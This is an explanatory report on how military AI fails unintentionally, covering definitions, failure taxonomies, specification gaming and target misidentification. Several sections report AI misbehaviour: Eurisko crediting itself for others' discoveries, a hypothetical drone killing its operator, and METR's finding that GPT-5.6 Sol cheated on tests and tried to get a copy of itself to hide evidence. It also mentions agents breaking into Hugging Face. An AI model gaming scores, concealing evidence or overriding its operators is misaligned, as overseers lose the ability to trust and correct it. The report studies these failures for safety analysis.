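# Unintended failures of military AI in cyber operations, autonomous weapons and intelligence

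## Military AI systems and what counts as an unintended failure

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that once took a trained person, such as breaking into a computer network, steering a missile onto a ship, or picking one vehicle out of hours of drone footage. Some of it is decades old. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Much of the newer software uses machine learning, which can work very well on average and still go wrong in ways its makers have trouble predicting. An unintended failure occurs when a military AI system causes harm that neither its designers nor its commanders intended.

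The label "AI" covers many different military systems. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) review these systems and argue that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. For example, a facial recognition tool can mix up two faces, while a program that translates intercepted phone calls can mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Their argument seems right, and it means that any account of how these systems fail has to start with what they take in, what they put out, and who acts on the output.

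### How the software learns

In machine learning, a training program finds rules from examples that engineers collect, whereas in ordinary programming engineers write the rules themselves. To build a tank detector, for example, engineers gather many thousands of images, label each one "tank" or "no tank", and feed them to a statistical model, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. The training program compares the model's answer for each image with the label and adjusts the numbers to bring the answer closer to the label. After enough rounds, the engineers freeze the numbers and test the model on images from outside the collection. For each image, the model outputs a score, such as 0.93 for "tank", and someone has to choose the score above which the system responds.

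The model learns what a tank is only from the labelled images, which are its training data, because nobody has written a definition for it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes some problems that follow. Even the people who run such a system don't fully understand the logic it has learned, since that logic lies in the relations among many numbers. They also can't prove mathematically how the system will behave, so they can only test it on many cases and observe the results.

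The algorithm in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals a little over nine hours of footage at 24 frames a second, the rate of cinema film, or under four hours at 60. The comparison is a bit unfair because, as they acknowledge, the developers probably chose the images carefully. The range of vehicles, seasons and angles in the frames matters more than the running time, and the total number of frames doesn't show how wide that range is.

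A detector gives one answer per image, while an AI agent works through a task, such as mapping a network, in a series of steps. The model proposes a step, a program carries it out using the agent's tools, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for military systems that plan, test and carry out actions over many steps. As the Just Security essay points out, it isn't clear where these systems fall in the Pentagon's existing categories.

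### Three kinds of system

Cyber tools and agents take in facts about other people's computers, such as which machines answer, what software they run, and which passwords work. They are unusual because their output, commands or code that run on those machines, is itself the action. Once an operator launches an agent, nobody has to approve each step before it takes effect. Many cyberweapons contain no AI and just follow fixed instructions. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a virus that AI might make possible, which would adapt itself to many types of hardware, search for security holes, and write deceptive emails in the style of the victim's own correspondence. They were extrapolating from the text generators of 2015 and 2016, which were much weaker than today's.

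An autonomous weapon takes in sensor readings (a camera image, a radar return, a radio emission) and applies force. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (reprinted in DefenseScoop, 2023). That includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without that person. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The core wording has changed little since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person.

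Whether a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its operating procedure as well as its technology. Anduril's Altius can run an entire mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. If the procedure left that decision to the drone, the same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon. Russia's V2U, which loiters until it finds something to strike, seems to attack without that human decision. Ukrainian intelligence says it chooses and attacks targets with no operator involved, even where jamming has cut the radio link, though this is one belligerent's account of the other's weapon. Some weapons switch between operator control and autonomy in flight. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module for the last stretch of an attack that lets a drone keep following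 its target after losing contact with its pilot.

Decision-support systems are intelligence and targeting software that produces information for people to act on, such as a face match, a summary of an intercepted call, or a list of possible targets ranked by priority. Wood and colleagues, relying mostly on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe Israel's Lavender as a database that gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. The people with the highest scores go forward for possible lethal attack. A companion system, Gospel, does something similar for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel maintains that a human must approve every attack, and has played down the technology as a sort of glorified Excel sheet.

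This kind of software is used in the early part of the kill chain, the sequence of finding, identifying, reviewing, approving and striking a target. An autonomous weapon carries out the end of the chain, or apparently all of it in the case of the V2U. UNIDIR pointed out in 2016 that the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon cover only what happens from launch onward, so they miss software that has already influenced the choice of target.

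The human role in targeting may also change. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current practice, a human initiates the action. An official told the reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which is consistent with the doctrine because the doctrine concerns the future. But the Pentagon has also announced a network of AI agents to support targeting decisions, which puts agents inside the decision-support software.

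Official safeguards cover military AI unevenly. The main American rules on autonomy in weapons are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can understand, and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. But it expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. An agent that attacks networks therefore falls outside the directive, and a standalone program that ranks targets appears to as well, though other rules may apply to them. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

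### Failure measured against intent

Whether a weapon has failed has to be judged by what the people responsible intended, because a missile that kills someone may have worked perfectly. Civilian engineers can usually treat harm as a sign of failure, as when a car runs over a pedestrian.

UNIDIR distinguishes a "failure" from an "accident". A failure is any loss of intended function, such as a missile not leaving its tube. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or that causes harm at a time or place nobody intended. In this report, an unintended failure is system behaviour that causes harm and that neither the designers nor the commanders intended. The only significant difference from UNIDIR's accident is that the harm can also be to property and networks, which is important for cyber tools.

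A weapon can hit the kind of target its makers intended and still fail because it struck at the wrong time or place. A munition that hits an enemy barracks an hour after a ceasefire is one example. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to complete an attack within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to break off or seek more input from the operator. This gives engineers a time limit and a boundary on a map to work with, which are much easier to check against events than a person's intention.

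A commander's intentions don't cover every situation, though. In an example from the Just Security essay, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation and never considered whether the drones should hunt for single tanks in the same area. If a drone hits a farm tractor, that is plainly an unintended failure. A strike on a lone tank from the original formation is harder to classify, and reasonable people could disagree, because the commander wanted that tank destroyed but never approved a search for it.

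### Yampolskiy's matrix

If intent is the standard for judging failure, the next question is what causes a system to depart from it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made what he believed was the first systematic attempt at an answer in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He sorted dangerous systems by the cause of the danger and by whether it arose before or after deployment.

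| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Designers build the system to do harm, or a saboteur alters it | Bugs, badly weighted goals, no means of correcting the system later | The software comes from an unknown source | The system improves itself and acquires properties nobody planned |
| After deployment | Hackers or users turn a safe system to harm | Hidden bugs surface, the system misreads an order, a user gives a foolish one | A cosmic ray or a hardware defect flips a bit in memory | A self-improving system changes its behaviour, or conceals its aims until it can act |

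Yampolskiy classifies military robots, drones and cyberweapons as dangerous "on purpose", and calls them the main type of purposefully dangerous AI. He puts design errors in a separate category, "by mistake". These categories don't make clear where a drone belongs if its designers meant it to kill soldiers but its recognition software also identifies farmers as targets.

The flawed drone belongs in both columns. He more or less concedes this, writing that most of the problems could fit several categories and that he entered each where it was most likely to occur. He adds that a deliberately harmful design can contain every other type of unsafe component. The categories overlap because he asks how a system became dangerous, and any weapon is dangerous because somebody built it to be. If the question is instead how the weapon became dangerous to people nobody meant to harm, the flawed drone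 belongs only under "by mistake".

The same adjustment resolves another odd classification in the table. Yampolskiy lists as a mistake an AI that works exactly as its makers wish but that outsiders find abhorrent, such as one the Islamic State might build to enforce its version of religious law. However bad that system is, it isn't an unintended failure. The flipped bit is one, because nobody intended the result, even though nobody made a design error in the ordinary sense.

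Turchin and Denkenberger built a later classification on this one and split the human causes more finely. Besides error and "terror", they include people who knowingly accept a small chance of a very large harm because they stand to gain, and groups of actors whose interaction, as in an arms race, produces something none of them wanted. The first of these additions is useful for defence, because an official who fields a half-tested weapon to beat a rival hasn't blundered and doesn't wish anyone harm. Turchin and Denkenberger also hold that although catastrophes usually combine errors at several levels, most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. This is contestable. UNIDIR follows the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied "system accidents", in which the parts of a complicated machine interact in ways the operators can't see. It may then be unclear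 which component went wrong, if any single one did.

### Errors of well-meaning designers

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, are mostly interested in villains. Their paper is about how someone might create a malevolent AI on purpose, and their method is to take the advice in the safety literature and turn it upside down. Along the way, though, they list what would produce the same result in the hands of designers who are ill-informed but mean no harm:

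- releasing the system straight onto public networks without testing it
- giving it unlimited information, including personal information about people
- setting it specific goals whose consequences and side effects nobody has vetted
- putting it in charge of critical infrastructure, such as power plants, communications, financial markets or nuclear weapons
- working without oversight by qualified experts
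- working in secret, on closed software and hardware

They give no data for the main part of the list, only the remark that most experts would agree. That part is still plausible, because tests, vetted goals, outside experts and open code all give people a chance to catch errors, while access to infrastructure and personal data makes any missed error more harmful.

Many of these errors are normal working conditions in a defence programme. An intelligence agency exists to gather information about people. A cyber tool may have to operate on public networks. Secrecy is the default, and Pistono and Yampolskiy mention "national security" as one of the covers under which a group could work unobserved. Their case against secrecy relies on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. They admit that open code also helps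 people who want to convert a safe product into a harmful one, and that they don't know how to prevent this. The objection is much stronger for a weapon, since an enemy who has the recognition software can study it to work out how to fool it. A defence ministry that wants outside reviewers has to find ones with security clearances, and it will have fewer of them than a public project would.

The paper says little about militaries building AI carelessly. The military comes first in its list of groups that might want a malevolent AI, which they could use to achieve dominance through cyberweapons and robot soldiers. The paper later argues that a malevolent AI would avoid open force, because armies are noticeable and people would organise against it. If it did need a war, it could exploit lax security around the world's nuclear weapons (the paper uses a count of 10,144) or take over military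 robots, drones and cyberweapons. The paper therefore treats armed forces as developers with bad aims and as sources of weapons that such an AI could seize. Applying the list of innocent errors to them extends the paper's argument, but the extension is straightforward.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

Neither of those schemes explains what goes wrong inside a working system. Arnold and Toner (2021) give the most useful breakdown of these failures in *AI Accidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. They credit the framework to a safety team at the AI company DeepMind.

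A failure of robustness happens when a system receives abnormal or unexpected input and malfunctions. In one hypothetical example, a missile-defence system called Global Eye can launch interceptors by itself when it detects an incoming missile with high certainty. Odd atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare on the horizon, and the software mistakes the glare for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. The underlying cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions in which people use it.

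A specification failure happens when a system achieves its objective, but the objective omits something its makers wanted. In another of Arnold and Toner's stories, managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys the machines upstream, so no chips arrive for packaging and the line never breaks down.

A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. In one example, a program that routes ambulances starts sending patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Eve. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because its strange decisions have always turned out well before.

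These scenarios are fiction, although Arnold and Toner based most of them on real incidents. The classes also differ somewhat in kind, since poor robustness and bad specification produce the wrong behaviour, whereas poor assurance is the reason nobody stops it. A serious accident will often require both kinds of failure. In the Global Eye scenario, glare causes the error, but the interceptors launch because the designers removed the delay in which a person might have objected.

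Both military scenarios in the brief are failures of robustness. That probably reflects what was easy to imagine in 2021 more than anything particular to armies, since a badly chosen objective can do at least as much damage in a weapon as in a factory.

### Hard cases

If a commander orders a strike on a headquarters expecting five civilians next door to die, and five die, the strike may be a crime, but it is not an unintended failure, because the system did what everyone responsible meant it to do. If planning software predicted five deaths and fifty people die because the prediction was wrong, that is an unintended failure. Similarly, the 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, counts collateral damage as part of an "unintended engagement" only when the damage goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's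 intent allow.

Error rates that a commander accepts in advance are harder to classify. Suppose the commander approves a list of targets knowing that roughly one name in ten is wrong. In a sense the commander has accepted those deaths too. But the neighbours of the headquarters die as a side effect of a system that worked, while the wrong name is on the list because the system flagged someone it should have passed over (a false positive). Nobody intended that person to be a target. Each such death is therefore still an unintended failure, although the commander's foreknowledge makes it more culpable.

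A failure can be unintended even when an enemy causes it deliberately by fooling a sensor. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system, work out which painted patterns it will classify as "enemy", and put those patterns on the roofs of school buses. Air Force analysts trust the alerts and order strikes that kill 140 children. This counts as an unintended failure because the definition is based on what the system's own designers and commanders intended. The sources treat enemy action differently. UNIDIR includes jamming, hacking and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the causes of failure, while Yampolskiy classifies hacking as "on purpose". The inclusive view seems better for deception, partly because the Department of Defense requires its weapons to work against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, so a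 weapon fooled by a foreseeable decoy has not met its specification. A drone that a hacker seizes and flies into a crowd is a different case, because it is carrying out the attacker's intention without malfunctioning.

Suppose a criminal gang steals an intelligence agency's tool for getting into foreign networks and uses it to lock up a hospital's computers. This is deliberate misuse following a lapse in security, because the tool did what the gang wanted, even though its designers never intended the attack. If the tool then spreads to networks that the gang had no interest in, the spread is an unintended failure. Turchin and Denkenberger worry about a larger version, in which an AI virus that a state made to attack one enemy's infrastructure ends up striking the whole world, perhaps by accident. The original agency still bears some responsibility for misuse of a stolen tool. Pistono and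 Yampolskiy argue that anyone who deliberately weakens a system's security leaves it open to whoever can run the exploit, and an agency that stockpiles such tools can hardly claim that theft was unthinkable. But that is a point about negligence and security research, and counting every misuse of a stolen tool as a "failure" would make the term too broad to be useful.

In the last case, an operator who means to hit an enemy believes the screen and approves a wrong recommendation. It makes sense to count this as a system failure, because the "system" here is the software and the person together. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon's 2023 directive keeps human error and faulty interaction between people and machines on its list of causes of failure. UNIDIR warns that adding automation can make people's jobs harder and leave them with a poorer grasp of what is going on. It also warns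 that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Wood and colleagues add that the way a program presents a recommendation can predispose people to accept it.

Some operator decisions fall outside the definition of an unintended failure. An operator who knowingly approves a wrong name has misused the system. One who overrules a correct recommendation and hits the wrong house has made an ordinary human error, unless a confusing display led to it. The definition does cover an operator who gets a few seconds for each name and approves them all without checking, and most of the blame in that case probably belongs to whoever set the pace.

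## Objectives that leave out what commanders meant

A military AI system with working sensors, good training data and an alert operator can still cause unintended harm if its objective leaves out something the commander wanted. Arnold and Toner's chip factory was an invented example of this kind of specification failure. Real examples exist too, but the best documented come from games and tests rather than combat.

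Suppose a commander wants to silence an enemy's air defences without harming the nearby town. Engineers have to turn that goal into a score that a computer can calculate for thousands of candidate plans, so they choose something they can count, such as radars destroyed. The program then generates plans, scores each one and keeps the best. If one plan destroys an extra radar by cutting power to the whole district, it gets a higher score, because the score doesn't include the hospital's loss of electricity. The program will select a plan with even a slightly higher score, however much the plan damages things the score leaves out.

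A staff officer with the same orders would probably leave the hospital's power on without being told. Arnold and Toner make this point about social media companies, whose software recommends whatever keeps users engaged, including conspiracy theories and hate speech. The software couldn't work out, as a human employee could have, that "maximise engagement" didn't cover such content, and the companies have had to keep patching it. The contrast between people and software is less sharp now than it was in 2021, because a current language model can explain why an army shouldn't black out a hospital. But recent test results suggest it may not act on that knowledge while pursuing a score.

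Researchers also use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies "specification gaming" to systems that find unexpected ways to satisfy their instructions while violating the intention behind them. Arnold and Toner mention a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding.

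### What a penalty can fix

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for harm. For example, a planning program might have to choose between Plan A, which destroys 10 targets and harms nothing else, and Plan B, which destroys 12 targets but causes 5 units of harm to things outside the target list. With one point per target, B wins by 12 to 10. If the engineers subtract 2 points for each unit of harm, B's score falls to 12 − (2 × 5) = 2, and A wins by 10 to 2.

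A rough guess at how bad the harm is can help a lot, because the penalty doesn't have to be exact. B's score is 12 − 5p, where p is the penalty per unit, so any penalty above 0.4 puts A ahead.

But a penalty also lets a plan make up for prohibited harm by destroying more targets. A plan that destroys 30 targets and causes 9 units of harm scores 30 − 18 = 12, which beats A, even if the commander would never accept 9 units of harm for any number of targets. To prevent this, engineers can reject every plan above a fixed level of harm. They can also raise the penalty, but at 20 points per unit, a plan that destroys 10 targets and causes one unit of harm scores −10, so doing nothing scores better, which may or may not be what the commander wants.

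Neither remedy helps with a harm that nobody listed. For example, Plan C destroys 12 targets and causes none of the harms on the engineers' list, but it cuts off the town's water.

| Plan | Targets destroyed | Listed harm | Unlisted harm | Score without penalty | Score with 2-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | None | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 5 | None | 12 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 0 | Town loses its water | 12 | 12 |

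C wins under the improved score, and would win even with a penalty of a thousand points, because the program multiplies the penalty by zero. The score will account for the water supply only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

Searching through more plans makes this worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets a top score by causing a harm that nobody listed. A staff that compares 20 plans picked at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. A program that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find several and rank them at the top.

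### Legal fleets that the rule-makers never expected

In July 1981 a computer program called Eurisko designed the fleet that won a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits and had to follow more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. *EURISKO* (1983), by the program's creator, Lenat, reports that the game's designers had run their own computer analysis and concluded that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet. Most players brought similar fleets.

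Eurisko also started from a fleet of 20 large ships. It altered the design, simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, and turned the differences between winner and loser into new design rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that it simulated some 10,000 of these battles. Lenat, then at Stanford University, reviewed the results each morning, threw out rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

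The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the enemy sank 50 of these ships in four exchanges of fire but lost 19 of its own 20, and it lost its last ship in the fifth exchange.

Some of the fleet's strength came from oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, enough to fight as well as before. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. If a battle went badly, that ship could stay in the front line while the others withdrew for repairs before the battle began again. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

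Lenat acknowledged that these were loopholes in the game and that few of them would be useful to a real navy. He wanted to win the tournament, so for him this wasn't an unintended failure, and nobody was harmed. But a navy that used the same simulator to choose real ships would have got a fleet suited to the simulator rather than to real combat.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning the repairs among other things. Lenat (1983) says in a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole rewarded a damaged ship for sinking itself, since it would otherwise have slowed the whole fleet. Eurisko won again, and Lenat told Johnson that the organisers said they would end the tournaments if he came back and won a third time. The organisers had the same problem as plan C, because each new rule dealt with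 a trick somebody had already seen and Eurisko went on searching for others.

### Head-on attacks in a simulated dogfight

In August 2020, DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a contest in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range. The winning program, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

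Heron trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts at a task and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a higher score. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) describes the program's flying as extremely aggressive. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which also had a program in the contest, Heron's program won by facing its opponents and shooting, which is difficult to do and which fighter pilots don't typically try.

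The simulator suited these tactics. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explains that the aircraft did damage by holding an imaginary cone, 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, on the target instead of firing a gun. The program had perfect information about both aircraft, while the pilot had to look around through a virtual-reality headset. In real air combat, two fighters flying straight at each other may collide, and each gives the other a shot.

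How much that risk matters depends on what the air force wants. Heron's program scored 213 kills against other programs and lost its own aircraft 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. If each kill and each loss came from a separate fight, the program lost about 7 per cent of its fights. An aircraft that took the same risk ten times would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving all ten. Those odds hardly matter in a contest, where the loser gets a new aircraft for the next round. An air force would need to decide how many kills an aircraft and its pilot are worth, and put that value into the score.

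The trials succeeded in their stated purpose, though. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' paper, describes that purpose as finding out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, and the agents did. The head-on attack may even be a good tactic that cautious humans neglect. The trials are relevant here because they show how closely a learned tactic can fit the conditions of a contest. An air force that put the same program in a real aircraft would be using tactics fitted to those conditions.

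### Interfering with the score

The best-known military story about a bad objective is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which cost the drone points, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Many news reports treated this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied that it had run one, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

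The story is no evidence of how drones behave. It also depends on an odd design, in which the drone gets points for attacks its operator has forbidden. If engineers awarded points only for approved attacks, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator. A version of the problem would remain, though, because the drone could raise its score by making doubtful targets look convincing to the operator.

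Programs do sometimes raise their scores by interfering with the scoring, and Lenat saw it happen about forty years before Hamilton's talk. Eurisko gave each of its own rules a value, up to about 1,000, based on how useful the rule had been. One new rule quickly reached 999, and Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see why until they watched it run. Whenever another part of the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This behavior was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could rewrite any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

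Much more capable systems still do this. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test involves over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests METR would run on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

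METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The measured time horizon depends enormously on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
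| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It also warns that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The company had little reason to hide the problem, since it admits to instances of cheating in its own technical report on the model, as Buntz (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

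These were software tasks, so the result doesn't show how often a military system would do the same. But it makes it hard to argue that greater capability alone will fix the problem. The harm can also spread beyond a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous behaviour too. It would worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might just have learned to avoid detection. That worry seems reasonable, because the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Training a model not to use the tricks its makers have caught, like the Traveller organisers' new rules, leaves other tricks available, and the model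 may also learn to hide them.

### Orders and rules of engagement

A soldier might object that no army gives a machine only a score to maximize. Orders confine a mission to a particular purpose, place and time. Rules of engagement set out when troops may use force, and a plan that breaks them is unacceptable no matter how many targets it destroys. The examples are also limited to a science-fiction war game, a simulated contest, an imaginary drone and some coding tests, so they can't be used to estimate how often fielded weapons fail in this way.

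The objection is partly right. Firm limits work better than penalties when the commander means "never", but somebody still has to translate them into things a computer can measure. Rules of engagement rely on ideas such as hostile intent and proportionate force, which people interpret using their training and common sense. If engineers define hostile intent as a certain speed and heading towards a base, an ambulance rushing to that base may count as hostile. Their definition is another simplified objective, and it can leave things out just as the first one did. Even long, detailed rules can have such gaps, as in the Traveller tournament, where Eurisko's fleets obeyed over a hundred pages of rules.

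Software can also break a rule that nothing enforces. METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that a task disallows, which suggests that telling a capable model not to do something isn't enough. It is safer to put the limit where the system can't reach it, as Lenat did with his protected code. For example, it is much harder for an agent to damage a hospital's network without the password than with the password and an instruction not to use it.

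How much freedom a system has therefore matters more than whether it counts as a weapon. Planning software that can combine hundreds of aircraft, routes and targets has too many options for its designers to check each one against what the commander meant, and so does an AI agent moving through a computer network. A missile with a few minutes of fuel, a small search area and a short list of target types can do very little that its designers haven't considered. The soldier's objection is mostly right about a weapon like that, and the more likely danger is that it follows its instructions exactly but mistakes a bus for a tank.

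## Autonomous weapons that misidentify what they see

An autonomous weapon can follow sound orders and still kill the wrong people if it misidentifies what those orders refer to. Armed forces have measured how often their recognition software makes this mistake, but they have published few of the results, and most of those are several years old.

### From image to attack

A drone that hunts tanks starts with a camera image, which its software receives as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each point. The model processes the grid in layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and corners, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a gun barrel or a row of wheels. These patterns, called features, are whatever helped the model sort its training images, so they can include things that happened to appear alongside tanks, such as sand or track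 marks.

The model uses the features to calculate a confidence score for each kind of object it was trained to recognize. If the score for "tank" is above the chosen threshold, the drone steers into the object and explodes; otherwise, it flies on. Designers can also require the score to stay high over several images in a row. This helps when a momentary glare causes the error, but not when the model misclassifies a bus as a tank throughout the approach.

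No threshold prevents both missed targets and false positives. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, first in conditions like those in its model's training data and then in snow. These numbers are invented, but raising the threshold can only increase missed targets and reduce false positives, or leave either count unchanged.

| Threshold | Tanks missed, familiar conditions | Civilian vehicles attacked, familiar conditions | Tanks missed, snow | Civilian vehicles attacked, snow |
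|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 80 | 40 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 20 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 4 | 85 | 25 |

With a threshold of 0.95 in familiar conditions, the drones attack 60 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, so about 6 per cent of attacks are mistakes. In snow, with the same software and threshold, they attack 15 tanks and 25 civilian vehicles, so most of the attacks are mistakes.

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a commander thinks hitting a civilian vehicle is 9 times as bad as destroying a tank is good, an attack is worthwhile only when the chance that the target is a tank exceeds 0.9, because at 0.9 the expected benefit (0.9 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.1 × 9). If the commander thinks it is 99 times as bad, the chance must exceed 0.99.

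In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes how some American planners think about a war in the western Pacific. They would treat everything inside a certain area of sea as hostile, on the assumption that merchant ships had had time to leave. The software would then only need to detect that something was there, without telling one ship from another. This makes recognition much easier, but avoiding mistaken attacks then depends on the assumption being correct. A fishing boat that never got the warning would look like any other target, and so might one of the navy's own vessels.

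### Unfamiliar conditions

The snow in the table is a case of distribution shift, which Arnold and Toner illustrated with their imaginary missile-defence system. The problem is unusually hard to avoid for weapons. Car makers can film pedestrians and traffic lights from every angle and in all weathers, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. An army may have huge amounts of overhead footage but almost nothing from the height and angle at which a small drone will attack.

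Light and weather change the image even when the object stays the same. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on the UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns*, gives two hypothetical examples. A camera trained in the glare of a New Mexico missile range misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, and an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report, is most worried about errors that never came up in testing. Soldiers can watch for a known error, such as a camera confusing trees with civilians, but they have no reason to suspect one that nobody has seen.

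Targets also change as an enemy brings new vehicles, bolts metal cages onto old ones, and hides both under nets and branches. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times in 2026 that autonomous targeting works for large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". This is a serious restriction because armies put so much effort into camouflage.

People are probably harder to classify than vehicles because their behavior varies so much. A farmer may carry a length of pipe on his shoulder, and a family may crawl along a ditch to stay out of sight. If the training images showed armed men crouching and civilians walking upright, the model may treat crouching as a sign of a fighter, even though frightened civilians crouch too. Popular Science describes a much cruder error in a demonstration in October 2020, in which a sensor company's executive boasted that its algorithm could distinguish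 military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

A large and varied training set isn't enough if a weapon's makers tune it in only one place. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on data from many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time the weapon does badly on a European range, the engineers adjust it. After enough rounds, the model fits those ranges very closely, and it may have become worse in the tropics without anyone noticing.

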